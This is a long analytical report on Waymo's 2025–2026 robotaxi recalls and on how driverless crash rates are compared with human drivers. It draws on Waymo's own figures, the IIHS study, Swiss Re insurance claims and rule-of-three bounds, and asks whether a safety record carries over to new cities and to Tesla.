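Waymo then filed two more recalls and announced them on 20 November. One covers closed freeway lanes. The interim remedy is to keep the cars off freeways, and Waymo was still working on a permanent fix at the end of the month. Rivers puts the number of recalled vehicles at 4,488, apparently the whole fleet, but The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* cites a report of 3,871, the same number as in the earlier construction recall. The other recall concerns people directing traffic by hand.

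### Had the cars left their domain?

According to Waymo's declared list, the cars in California were inside their domain. They were in the mapped area, and the list included freeways and did not exclude construction zones. On that reading, the cars failed at ordinary driving, in conditions Waymo had told the state they could handle.

A car that passes the cones has arguably left its domain, even though its position, speed and weather are all permitted. California's regulations define the domain as the one in which a system "is designed to properly operate", and nobody designed Waymo's system to drive at speed among road workers. On this reading, the car's mistake at the cones caused an exit that it did not recognise.

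The declared list of operating conditions is a better guide to a system's domain than how well the system handles a situation, because outsiders can read the list. If every situation that a system handles badly counted as outside its domain, no system could fail inside its domain, and the declaration would be worthless as a promise.

For engineers, the cause of a failure matters more than its label. According to the NHTSA report on the construction recall, the system either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding another freeway hazard. Excluding construction zones from the domain would not fix the first problem, because a car has to recognise a zone before it can apply the exclusion. It might help with the second by making the cones a firm boundary, but that boundary would need exceptions, since driving through cones is sometimes better than hitting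 a stopped lorry.

The DMV's restriction avoids the recognition problem. Waymo's driverless cars no longer need to detect closed lanes on California freeways, because their maps show which roads are freeways.

### Floods, school buses and hand signals

Waymo's other recalls involve different conditions, and in most of them the car did detect something.

| Recall | Condition | What the car did | First remedy |
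|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 | A stopped bus with flashing lights or its stop arm out | Yielded, then moved off too early | Software update |
| Flooded roads, May 2026 | Deep water on a faster road | Detected the water, slowed and drove on | Tighter weather limits and changed maps |
| Freeway construction, July 2026 | Closed ramps and lanes | Missed the closure or gave it too little priority | Software update and better data on planned closures |
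| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | Closed lanes | Entered the lane and kept driving | No freeway driving |
| Manual traffic control, November 2026 | Police hand signals | Did not stay stopped | Software update |

The flood recall began with an empty car in San Antonio on 20 April 2026. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that the car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit, detected water that might be too deep to cross, and "proceeded at reduced speed". The car recognized the hazard at least in part, but it had no rule to stop for possible deep water on a faster road.

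This case does not fit neatly with the four above, which assume that a car acts on what it recognises. A monitor must both detect a hazard and reliably trigger the fallback when it does. Otherwise, the car treats floodwater as just another factor to weigh against keeping up with traffic.

Waymo restricted its 3,791 affected cars on the day of the incident. It used weather controls and map changes to exclude conditions with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. It was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the report in May. The interim remedy replaces a scene condition (whether the water is too deep) with conditions known in advance (whether heavy rain is forecast and whether the road floods). That check is much more reliable, but it keeps cars off roads that turn out to be dry.

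School buses are a normal part of city traffic, so the school bus recall was not about cars leaving their domain. American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains that its cars did yield to the buses, but the system also had a feature meant to avoid holding up priority vehicles such as buses. The system could classify a waiting car as being in the way, and the car would then drive on past the bus.

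The fault came from a software release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the system predicts what other road users will do. The priority-vehicle feature was older and had not caused this behaviour before. No monitor of road conditions could have caught the change, because the buses and roads were still the same. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions, and updated all 3,067 cars by 17 November 2025.

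That fix is now in doubt as well. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry into it on 6 November 2026 and found that most of the reported incidents happened after the update was complete. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* had already reported at least five violations that the Austin school district recorded after Waymo told it of a software fix.

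The recall over hand signals resembles the one over school buses. Rivers reports that cars "failed to stay stopped" when police signalled to them, and that Waymo had fixed this with an update before it filed the recall notice. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, notes that police sometimes need drivers to ignore the normal rules of the road, so a car that obeys every traffic light can still do the wrong thing.

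California has begun to give cars some of this information directly. Under new state rules, local emergency officials can send manufacturers a temporary "do not enter" zone, Sierra Daily News reports. Driverless cars must stay out of the zone, and any already inside must leave. A car can then avoid a fire or a police operation by following a boundary on its map, without having to interpret the scene. But cars that arrive before an official issues the zone still have to recognise the emergency themselves. Such zones would also suit a traffic break poorly, because it moves along the freeway with the patrol cars.

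## What does the crash record of driverless cars show?

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles, meaning miles on public roads with no human driver in the car. Over that distance, they were in an estimated 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been on comparable roads. These figures reflect how the cars performed on the road, which an automation level does not. But they cover only one company's cars on ordinary streets in five metropolitan areas, and the size of the advantage depends heavily on how researchers estimate the human crash rate.

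### Waymo's figures

Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. Compared with the benchmark, its cars had 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, 82% fewer with any reported injury, and 82% fewer that set off an airbag in any vehicle.

Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against a benchmark of 3.77 for human drivers. That is about 180 injury crashes, compared with about 1,020 expected from human drivers over the same distance. The figure for serious injuries is based on far fewer crashes. Waymo's percentages imply three, one in Phoenix and two in San Francisco, where the benchmark predicts about 58. Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has not yet driven enough miles for a meaningful comparison.

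| Area | Rider-only miles (millions) | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Fewer injury crashes | Fewer airbag crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% | 77% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% | 84% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% | 77% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% | 90% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% | 92% |
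| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 82% |

The advantage is largest at junctions, where Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles against an expected 404. They had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians against an expected 93. The advantage is much smaller in front-to-rear collisions, with 88 against an expected 169, and these now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

The overall reductions have barely changed. An earlier Waymo update, at about 170 million miles, gave 92% for serious injuries, 82% for all injuries and 83% for airbag deployments. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) gave 94%, 82% and 82% at 220 million. The figures are stable partly because each update adds new miles to all the old ones. If the cars' injury rate had doubled over the last fifth of the total distance, the overall reduction would have fallen only from 82% to about 79%. A fault introduced by one software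 release, as the school-bus fault was, could therefore take a long time to show up in the total.

### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo's crash counts come from the reports it has to file under NHTSA's Standing General Order, which since 2021 has required named companies to report crashes involving driving automation. The human side is harder, because nobody records every crash by every driver. Waymo's researchers have published their method in peer-reviewed papers, including Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, which covered the first 56.7 million miles. In outline:

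1. Waymo takes state data on police-reported crashes and miles driven in the counties where it operates. It keeps only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways.
2. It divides the number of crashed vehicles by the number of miles.
3. It raises the injury rate to allow for crashes that nobody reported to the police.
4. It reweights the rate towards the parts of each city where its own cars drive most.

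The second step counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes because a fleet operator counts its own car whenever it is in a crash. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then collide. There has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100. A driverless car that crashes after 100 miles has the same record as either driver, but it would look twice as bad compared with the figure of one in 200. The national figures for 2022 were 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

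For the third step, Waymo uses an NHTSA estimate that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. At that rate, police learn of only 68 in every 100 injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human rate by 47%. Without this correction, Waymo's overall reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The 32% is a national figure, and Waymo acknowledges that reporting may differ between cities. Waymo does not adjust the human rates for airbag or serious-injury crashes, so if some of those also go unreported, the true reductions are larger than the published ones.

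The reweighting, introduced in October 2024 according to Waymo's release notes (2025), matters because crash rates vary within a city. If a city had 6 injury crashes per million miles in the centre and 2 in the suburbs, and ordinary drivers did a quarter of their driving in the centre, the city's average would be 3. A taxi fleet that did three-quarters of its driving in the centre should be compared with a benchmark of 5.

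Waymo cannot adjust for time of day in the same way, because the public mileage data are annual averages. Crash rates are higher late at night, so the benchmark would be too low for a fleet that does a larger share of its driving at those hours than other motorists do.

The comparison leaves out freeways, which makes it fairer because Waymo has driven few miles on them without a driver. But the 82% figure therefore does not cover the kind of driving that led California to bar Waymo's driverless cars from freeways.

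### How much depends on the city

The human benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, more than three times the 1.95 for Phoenix. Waymo's rate is slightly higher in San Francisco than in Phoenix, but the reduction there is 90% instead of 71% because the human rate is much higher. Waymo's San Francisco rate of 0.67 would be only a 66% reduction from the Phoenix benchmark.

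San Francisco also accounts for 30% of Waymo's miles but more than half of the injury crashes that the benchmark predicts, so an error in the city's benchmark would change the headline figure more than an error in any other city's. San Francisco's benchmark was higher, at 7.91, in an earlier version of Waymo's table. Waymo has since merged its service areas around the Bay, and the benchmark probably fell because more of the driving now takes place outside the dense city centre.

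### The IIHS study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American car insurers, published its own comparison in July 2026. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) used crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024, when Waymo's cars covered about 50 million miles without a driver. The researchers had to rely on Waymo for the mileage and on the companies for the crash descriptions, but chose the method and the data on human drivers themselves.

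The main problem in comparing driverless cars with human drivers was that companies had to report the slightest contact, while people mostly report crashes that seem worth reporting. One company filed a report because a car had scraped its underside while turning into a car park. Waymo accounts for this difference by comparing only injury and airbag crashes and adjusting the human injury rate upward for unreported crashes. Teoh and colleagues instead counted only the company-reported crashes that an ordinary driver would have reported to the police.

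The three researchers began with 1,692 records and removed duplicates to get 977 incidents. They then dropped 239 that did not happen on a public road, were not crashes, or happened while a person was driving, and two more that lacked a usable description. They read the remaining 736 descriptions and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had no expensive sensors or famous name on its side. They always answered yes if an airbag deployed, and usually answered no if someone complained of pain but then left the scene. At least two of the three had to agree, and they settled the rest by discussion.

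They answered "yes" for 80 crashes and "maybe" for 79, and kept both groups. Those 159 crashes are 22% of the 736. Waymo's cars accounted for 89 of them, including 64 without a human driver.

| City | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
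| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% higher |
| All | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

The 95% confidence interval for the overall figure runs from 60% to 75% below the human rate. The Austin result means very little because it comes from two crashes. With one fewer crash, Waymo's rate there would have been 48% below the human rate.

The driverless cars' injury crash rate was 81% below the human rate. That figure leaves out seven crashes of unknown severity, but even if all seven had injured someone, the rate would still be more than 70% lower.

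In the study's two-vehicle front-to-rear collisions, other drivers hit Waymo's cars from behind 13 times, and Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front twice. Per mile, Waymo's cars were 91% less likely than human drivers to hit the vehicle in front. They were also 40% less likely to be hit from behind, but there were so few crashes that this second difference could be due to chance.

Judging crashes from written descriptions is subjective, so Teoh and colleagues checked their answers against signs of police involvement in the reports. They found such signs in 68% of the "yes" crashes, 42% of the "maybes" and 16% of the "noes". They conclude that their method, if anything, overcounts the driverless cars' crashes, but the percentages do not quite support that. The "no" group is so large that 16% of it is about 92 crashes, which brings the total with signs of police involvement to roughly 180,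 slightly more than the 159 they counted. If Waymo's count rose in the same proportion, its crash rate would still be about 64% below human drivers'.

In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) used a language model to apply a similar written test to the crash descriptions. The model classed 27% as possibly reportable, compared with the 22% from IIHS. Jang also found that the descriptions often leave out relevant facts. The report form named a police agency for 512 crashes, but in 237 of these the description never mentioned the police and the model classed the crash as not reportable.

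### Why the IIHS and Waymo figures differ

The IIHS's headline figure of 68% includes crashes that only damaged property, while Waymo's 82% does not. For injury crashes, the two results are 81% and 82%, but the methods differ so much that the close match is partly luck.

Estimates of the human injury rate differ most in San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues compared Waymo with drivers across the whole urban area, including Oakland, although Waymo's driverless cars then worked mostly within the city. Their human injury rate is 1.27 per million miles. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes would raise it to about 1.87, still far below Waymo's benchmark of 6.71. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from where the driving took place.

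Replacing 6.71 with 1.87 as the San Francisco benchmark in Waymo's table would lower the reduction there from 90% to about 64%, and the overall reduction from 82% to about 71%. The lower benchmark is probably too low for Waymo, whose cars do much of their driving in the busiest streets, but it shows roughly how much a defensible change in the benchmark can alter the result. Even with this change, Waymo's rate would be well below the benchmark.

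Underreporting of human crashes is another likely cause of the 35% figure for San Francisco. According to Waymo, police records in California miss many crashes that only damage property, and it stopped displaying its own comparison of police-reported crashes in June 2025 partly for this reason. Missing human crashes make Waymo look worse by comparison. In the IIHS data, Waymo's injury crash rate in San Francisco was 76% below that of human drivers. In Phoenix, the bias may favor Waymo, because Arizona's damage threshold for reporting a crash was $300, compared with $1,000 in California and Texas, so its records include more minor human crashes.

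Neither comparison fully accounts for differences between the roads Waymo's cars used and those human drivers used. In the IIHS data, 48% of Waymo's crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. Without mileage for each speed limit, nobody can tell how much of Waymo's advantage comes from driving on slower streets.

### Empty cars and average drivers

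A driverless taxi often travels with nobody inside, so a crash has fewer people to injure. Of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved an empty car. Jang estimated the effect using all companies' driverless crashes that met a minimum severity. Someone was hurt in 28% of these, compared with 66% of similar human crashes. When the driverless car had passengers, someone was hurt in 44% of crashes, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap.

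If Waymo's injury rate rose in the same proportion as the increase from 28 to 44, it would be a little over 1 crash per million miles, still about 72% below the benchmark. This estimate is rough, partly because trips with passengers may use different roads from trips without them. Waymo cites its airbag figures as a check because its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car. The reduction in airbag crashes is also 82%.

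The benchmark also includes people who drive drunk, tired or distracted. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said so in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), where he called the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". Teoh and colleagues add that a lower crash rate than the human average does not by itself make a service safe. Sober, attentive drivers would be a stricter benchmark, but no public data show how many miles they drive.

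### Insurance claims

Insurance data don't depend on what people tell the police. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with a human baseline. The baseline covered more than 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles, according to Engadget's *Waymo's driverless cars are apparently an insurance company's dream*. Waymo's cars had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury.

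The study also used a stricter baseline of human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, many of which can brake automatically for an obstacle or warn of a collision. The reductions against this baseline were 86% and 90%, according to Waymo (2024). Better equipment in newer cars therefore explains little of the difference.

Liability claims also reflect fault, which crash rates ignore, because another party has to hold the insured car responsible. If someone rear-ends a Waymo at a red light, the collision will usually add to Waymo's crash count but not to the claims against it. That may be why the reduction is larger for claims than for crashes. The study covers less than a tenth of the miles Waymo has now driven, but *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a paper on pricing insurance for driverless cars, still cites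 its results.

### What crash counts leave out

Under the Standing General Order, an event counts as a crash only if it involves a physical impact. Waymo's school-bus violations involved no known collisions, so they do not affect its crash rate. A car that enters a closed lane and hits nothing does not affect the rate either, and a car that blocks a junction by stopping in it affects the rate only if another vehicle hits it.

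Waymo's comparison also leaves out crashes in which its own car touched nothing. For example, if a driverless car brakes hard for no reason and the driver behind swerves into a third vehicle, the order requires a report if the braking contributed to the crash or someone alleges that it did. Waymo excludes such crashes because police data do not list untouched vehicles. This makes the two sides of the comparison consistent, but any harm of this kind is missing from both.

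The reporting rules changed in June 2025. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) sets out what operators of automated driving systems must now report:

- within five days, any crash that involves a death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, a tow, or a vehicle striking a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user
- monthly, any other crash with property damage if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000, if no other vehicle was involved, or if the automated car struck something

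The data therefore no longer include gentle bumps by a driver into a stationary driverless car, but still include those by a driverless car into someone else. No data on human drivers follow that rule, so Waymo stopped comparing its property-damage crashes with theirs. The rule does not affect Waymo's comparisons of injury and airbag crashes.

A tow is also a poor sign of how serious a crash was, because operators tow an automated car that cannot resume driving itself even if it is barely damaged. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated car was towed and 159 in which the other vehicle was.

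Companies can also ask NHTSA to withhold three parts of a report: the version of the system, the description of the crash, and whether the car was inside its operational design domain. Consumer Reports (2026) argues that the details of a crash on a public road should rarely be confidential. It also objects that companies have to report only the crashes they learn of. This limit matters more for privately owned Level 2 cars than for taxi fleets, whose operators monitor the vehicles. Ford learned of one fatal crash involving its BlueCruise system from a social media post two weeks later.

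NHTSA has left the rules unchanged for now, though it plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation. It describes the order as a way to spot defects early, not to make "apples-to-apples" comparisons. It has declined to require reports of mileage or near misses.

### Operators that publish no mileage

NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* does not require companies to disclose how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily. According to Teoh and colleagues, other operators release little or no mileage data.

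In the IIHS data, Cruise, the driverless-taxi company that General Motors owned, had 41 possibly police-reportable crashes without a driver in the car, and Waymo had 64. Cruise's crash rate may have been much worse than Waymo's or similar to it, but nobody can calculate it without knowing how many miles Cruise's cars drove. The same is true of Zoox, another American operator.

Because mileage data are missing, Jang compares the types of crashes that driverless and human-driven cars have. Among driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024, the share in which one vehicle turned across another's path was less than half the human share. Single-vehicle crashes also made up a smaller share. In the more serious rear-end crashes, automated cars struck the vehicle in front about one-eighth as often as they were struck from behind. The pattern looks similar when the dominant operator is excluded, but so few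 crashes remain that the ratio could be anywhere from zero to almost one-half.

These shares cannot show that a company's cars are safe, because they would stay the same if a fleet had ten times as many crashes of every kind. Jang also used a language model to classify the crashes, and it chose the correct type in about 74% of those that could be checked against the report form.

None of these comparisons covers China, where Baidu and other companies also run driverless taxis. NHTSA's order applies only to crashes on American roads. A Chinese operator would need to publish both its total distance and its crashes, with a stated definition of a crash, before anyone could compare its crash rate with Waymo's.

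## Does a good record in one place carry over to another?

A good crash record carries over to a new place to the extent that cars face the same situations there. Waymo's injury crash rates in Austin and Atlanta are close to those in its older cities, so some of the record seems to carry over. But all five cities are warm, and the record covers only ordinary streets. It includes hardly any miles driven in snow, for example, so it can't be used to set an upper limit on the crash rate in snow.

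### Adding up the situations

Sort the miles driven in a city by kind of situation, such as a junction in daylight or a lane closed for roadworks. Each kind makes up some share of the miles and has its own crash rate. The city's overall crash rate is the sum, over all the kinds, of share times rate:

crash rate = (share 1 × rate 1) + (share 2 × rate 2) + (share 3 × rate 3) + …

Suppose a system has 0.4 injury crashes per million miles on quiet streets and 1.6 on busy ones. In city A, where 80% of its miles are on quiet streets, its overall rate is 0.64. In city B, where its miles are split evenly between the two, the rate is 1.0. The system drives just as well in B on each type of street, and anyone who knows the two rates and B's shares of miles can predict its overall rate there.

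An overall crash rate is much less informative than separate rates for each kind of situation, and it is weak evidence about situations that were rare when the operator compiled the record. If the overall rate in city A is 0.67 crashes per million miles and one kind of situation makes up 0.1% of the miles, the rate in that situation could be as high as 670 per million miles, which would mean that every crash happened there. In city B, where the same kind of situation makes up 5% of the miles, it could then add 33.5 crashes per million miles to the overall rate.

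A good record in one place does not measure how the cars handle situations that never arose there. Suppose 2% of the miles in city B are of a kind that Waymo's cars have never met, and on the other 98% the cars keep their current rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. The familiar miles would then contribute 0.66 to the city's overall rate. For that rate to reach the human benchmark of 3.77, the unfamiliar miles would have to contribute the remaining 3.11. That would require about 156 injury crashes per million unfamiliar miles, about 230 times the current rate.

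That is a wide margin, but it shrinks as the unseen share grows or the benchmark falls:

| Share of miles that are unseen | Unseen rate that reaches the overall benchmark (3.77) | Unseen rate that reaches the Phoenix benchmark (1.95) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 156 per million (230 times the known rate) | 65 per million (97 times) |
| 10% | 32 per million (47 times) | 13 per million (20 times) |
| 30% | 11 per million (16 times) | 5 per million (7 times) |

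A rate of 156 injury crashes per million miles is one every 6,400 miles. A system that performs poorly in a new condition would probably stay below that rate, but one that fails to recognise the condition at all might exceed it, and the existing record cannot rule that out.

The formula also assumes that each kind of situation is equally dangerous in both cities. Whether that is true depends on how finely someone sorts the miles. "Junctions" is too broad a category because it includes both quiet four-way stops and six-lane crossings. Finer categories make the rates more comparable, but the old city's record will then lack more of the categories found in the new city. In London, where Waymo plans to operate, traffic keeps to the left, so a right turn across oncoming traffic is the mirror image of a left turn in Phoenix. Engineers may have good reasons to expect the skill to carry over, but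 they cannot confirm it from the Phoenix mileage alone.

### What a clean record proves

Waymo's cars have had no crashes with serious injuries in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta, and Waymo reports a 100% reduction in such crashes in all three cities. The evidence for that figure is much stronger in some of these cities than in others, because a fleet can avoid a rare event for a long time by luck.

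The rule of three is a quick way to allow for luck in a crash-free record. If crashes happen at a steady average rate r per mile, the chance of having none in n miles is e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3. So if a fleet has driven n miles without a crash, 3/n is a 95% upper bound on its true crash rate. If the rate were any higher, the chance of a crash-free record would be less than 5%.

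| Area | Miles without a serious-injury crash (millions) | Upper bound per million miles | Human benchmark | Chance of a clean record at the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 15% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 3% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.04 | 0.15 | Less than 0.01% |

In Atlanta the upper bound is above the human benchmark. Human drivers would have had about two such crashes over the same distance, and a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had about a one in seven chance of having none. Waymo would need about 13.6 million miles in Atlanta without such a crash before the bound fell to the benchmark. The upper bound is just below the benchmark in Austin and well below it in Los Angeles.

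Waymo's pooled figure for serious injuries is much stronger than Atlanta's alone, but it applies to Atlanta only if the city resembles the other cities in the pool. Snow is the extreme case because, with no miles in snow, n is zero and the rule of three gives no bound.

### The 275 million miles

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, is the best-known use of this arithmetic. It calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Americans then had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without killing anyone. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. At the time, Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, had 55 cars and had covered about 1.3 million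 miles.

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles by the end of June 2026 and were adding roughly four million a week, so they must have passed 275 million in July. At that pace, they drive 275 million miles, a distance that once looked impossible to cover, in about 16 months.

Reaching the number does not settle Kalra and Paddock's question. The number applies only to a record without deaths, and a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. They were also considering vehicles that can drive anywhere a human can, so they used the death rate for all American roads. By the formula above, even a perfect record on Waymo's city streets would leave the death rate on rural highways or icy roads unknown.

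Kalra and Paddock gave much larger figures for harder tasks. Estimating a death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, and showing that a fleet's rate is 20% below the human one would take 11 billion. The SAE International paper *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such estimates rely on the Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few.

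The objection is sound. For a fleet with 80% fewer deaths than human drivers, the RAND formula gives a requirement of about 177 million miles, which is less than the 275 million that a fleet with no deaths would need. The formula must therefore be wrong in that range. The 275 million figure still holds because it does not depend on the bell curve.

Because injuries are far more common than deaths, it was always feasible to drive enough miles to assess injury rates. Kalra and Paddock estimated that it would take 3.9 million injury-free miles to show a rate no worse than that of human drivers, and 161 million miles to detect a 20% improvement.

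Their main conclusion was that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before releasing the cars. Waymo's mileage does not contradict this, because Waymo collected nearly all of it after opening its service to the public. In every new city, the service again opens before most of the miles are driven. The 13.6 million miles needed to settle the question of serious injuries in Atlanta have to be driven there, with passengers in the cars and other people on the road.

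### How Waymo opens a new city

Waymo enters a city in stages. Its cars first drive themselves with a trained specialist on board, then without one while carrying only employees. Waymo then opens the service to the public, often starting with people on a waiting list. In Houston and Dallas, it began carrying people from its list in February 2026 and opened to everyone in August, after serving more than 100,000 riders in Houston and nearly 150,000 in Dallas.

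In July 2026 Waymo was about to remove the specialists in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa. It was also repeating the specialist stage for a new vehicle, the Hyundai IONIQ 5, because changing the car can also affect the driving. Waymo handles freeways separately, and described driverless testing on Dallas freeways as the last step before offering those routes to riders. The pause in freeway rides in November showed that this testing had missed some problems in cities where Waymo had already completed it.

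These stages limit the harm from unexpected problems, since a specialist can intervene and a small fleet meets fewer people. They are less useful for measuring how safe the cars are in the new city. If a fleet of test cars drove 500,000 miles there without an injury crash, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 6 injury crashes per million miles, which is higher than most of Waymo's human benchmarks. Waymo has published its criteria for judging readiness, but its announcements do not give results for each new city.

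Waymo bases its argument for expansion on its method. It uses a safety case, a structured argument with supporting evidence, to decide whether a release is ready, and checks the crash record afterwards. Waymo says each round builds confidence that the process will "yield similar safety impact results" in new areas. The argument is reasonable, but it relies on Waymo's engineers to judge what is new in a city, and that judgement is hard to test from outside.

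Reconstructed crashes offer another kind of evidence. Waymo's researchers simulated fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, replacing one driver with Waymo's system. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the one responding. An operator could do the same with fatal crashes from a city it has not yet entered, to test its system on local dangers before driving millions of miles there. The results would depend on the accuracy of the simulation, and Waymo's researchers used crashes from a place where its cars already operated.

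### Did the record hold in Austin and Atlanta?

Waymo has not published a measure of how well its record carries over between cities, but its crash figures allow a rough test. Its rates imply about 165 injury crashes in 241.6 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles, or 0.68 per million miles. At that rate, its cars would have had about 14 injury crashes in Austin, but they had about 11. The combined rate for all four cities predicts about 6 in Atlanta, where they had 7.

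Both results fit the idea that the skill carried over. They are not true forecasts, because the older cities' totals include miles driven after the new cities opened. With only seven crashes, the true rate in Atlanta could be from about 0.3 to 1.7 per million, or up to two and a half times the rate elsewhere. But even the top of that range is far below Atlanta's human benchmark of 6.44.

Waymo's crash rate seems to carry over better than its percentage reduction relative to human drivers, because the rate differs little between the five areas and the percentage depends heavily on the local benchmark. The rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles is therefore a better starting point than the 82% reduction for estimating how Waymo would do in a new city. If human drivers there had only 1 injury crash per million miles, a rate of 0.67 would be a third lower.

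This result may not hold in other cities. Waymo chose these cities and prepared for each one, so they are probably easier for its system than a city picked at random. The published comparison also leaves out the newest places. Waymo says anyone can hail its cars in more than ten cities, but it shows crash rates only for areas with enough miles for a statistical comparison, which excludes Houston, Dallas and Nashville.

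Some of the year's recalls involved conditions that Waymo's earlier driving had not prepared it for. The car that drove into floodwater was in San Antonio, outside the five areas, whose crash rates had not revealed the problem. Software faults can also carry over from one place to another. The construction-zone incidents began in Phoenix and recurred in the San Francisco Bay Area.

### Snow and other countries

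Waymo acknowledges that its current cities have no appreciable snowfall, so neither its crash data nor its human benchmarks cover driving in snow. Denver will be a better test only if the cars keep driving when it snows. If Waymo excludes widespread snow there, as it does in California, and parks its fleet on snowy days, it could finish a year in Denver with a good crash record but hardly any miles in snow. The comparison with human drivers would also need care, because Denver's human crash figures would include the snowy days.

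Human drivers also crash more often in snow, so a self-driving system could do worse in snow than it does in Phoenix and still crash less often than the people driving around it. Nobody can tell from the current record whether Waymo's system would.

Moving to another country changes more driving situations at once. Waymo has announced plans for London, Munich and Singapore, where signs, lane markings and traffic law differ from those in the United States. In London and Singapore, people also drive on the left. Waymo is working with the insurer Allianz Partners on insurance, claims and safety research for its move into Europe. This work may eventually produce figures comparable with the Swiss Re study of Waymo's American claims. Waymo's published record does not yet include rider-only miles from any of these cities.

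### Driving without a detailed map

Tesla and the British company Wayve have built systems that do not depend on a detailed survey of each street. As the car moves, a neural network trained on recorded driving identifies lanes, signs and other traffic from the camera images. If this works well enough, expanding to a new city should take little local preparation, and a record from one city should be better evidence of how the system will perform in the next.

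Tesla has begun to test this without drivers. Its taxi service opened in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, each with a safety monitor on board. The cars had 14 reported crashes in the service's first eight months (Bloomberg, *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months*, 2026). Tesla started removing the monitors on 22 January 2026 and has since released several figures for its driverless miles.

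In July, Tesla's head of AI announced 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Even if "notable" covered every injury crash, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the injury-crash rate at 7.9 per million miles, above all of Waymo's human benchmarks. A fleet with the human injury-crash rate for Austin would cover that distance without an injury crash about 29% of the time.

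*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter critical of Tesla, reports that the fleet had driven nearly 2 million driverless miles by the end of September. It found 24 driverless crashes in the company's reports to NHTSA: three a month from May to July, nine in August and six in September. One crash put someone in hospital.

These numbers do not show that Tesla's driverless cars are less safe than human drivers, despite the newsletter's title. Twenty-four crashes in 2 million miles is 12 per million, but that count can include minor bumps that human drivers would never report. One injury crash in 2 million miles is 0.5 per million, close to Waymo's rate in Austin. But because that rate is based on a single crash, the true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to 2.8 per million. The top of that range is slightly better than the human benchmark for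 Austin and about five times Waymo's rate.

Tesla published its first safety report on its driverless ride-hailing service on 22 October. DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026), a machine-written news brief, gives the distance driven as 4.99 million kilometres (3.1 million miles) in seven cities by 18 October. It lists no injuries, no airbag deployments and no collisions with pedestrians or cyclists. The expected figures for human drivers over that distance are nine injury crashes and four airbag deployments.

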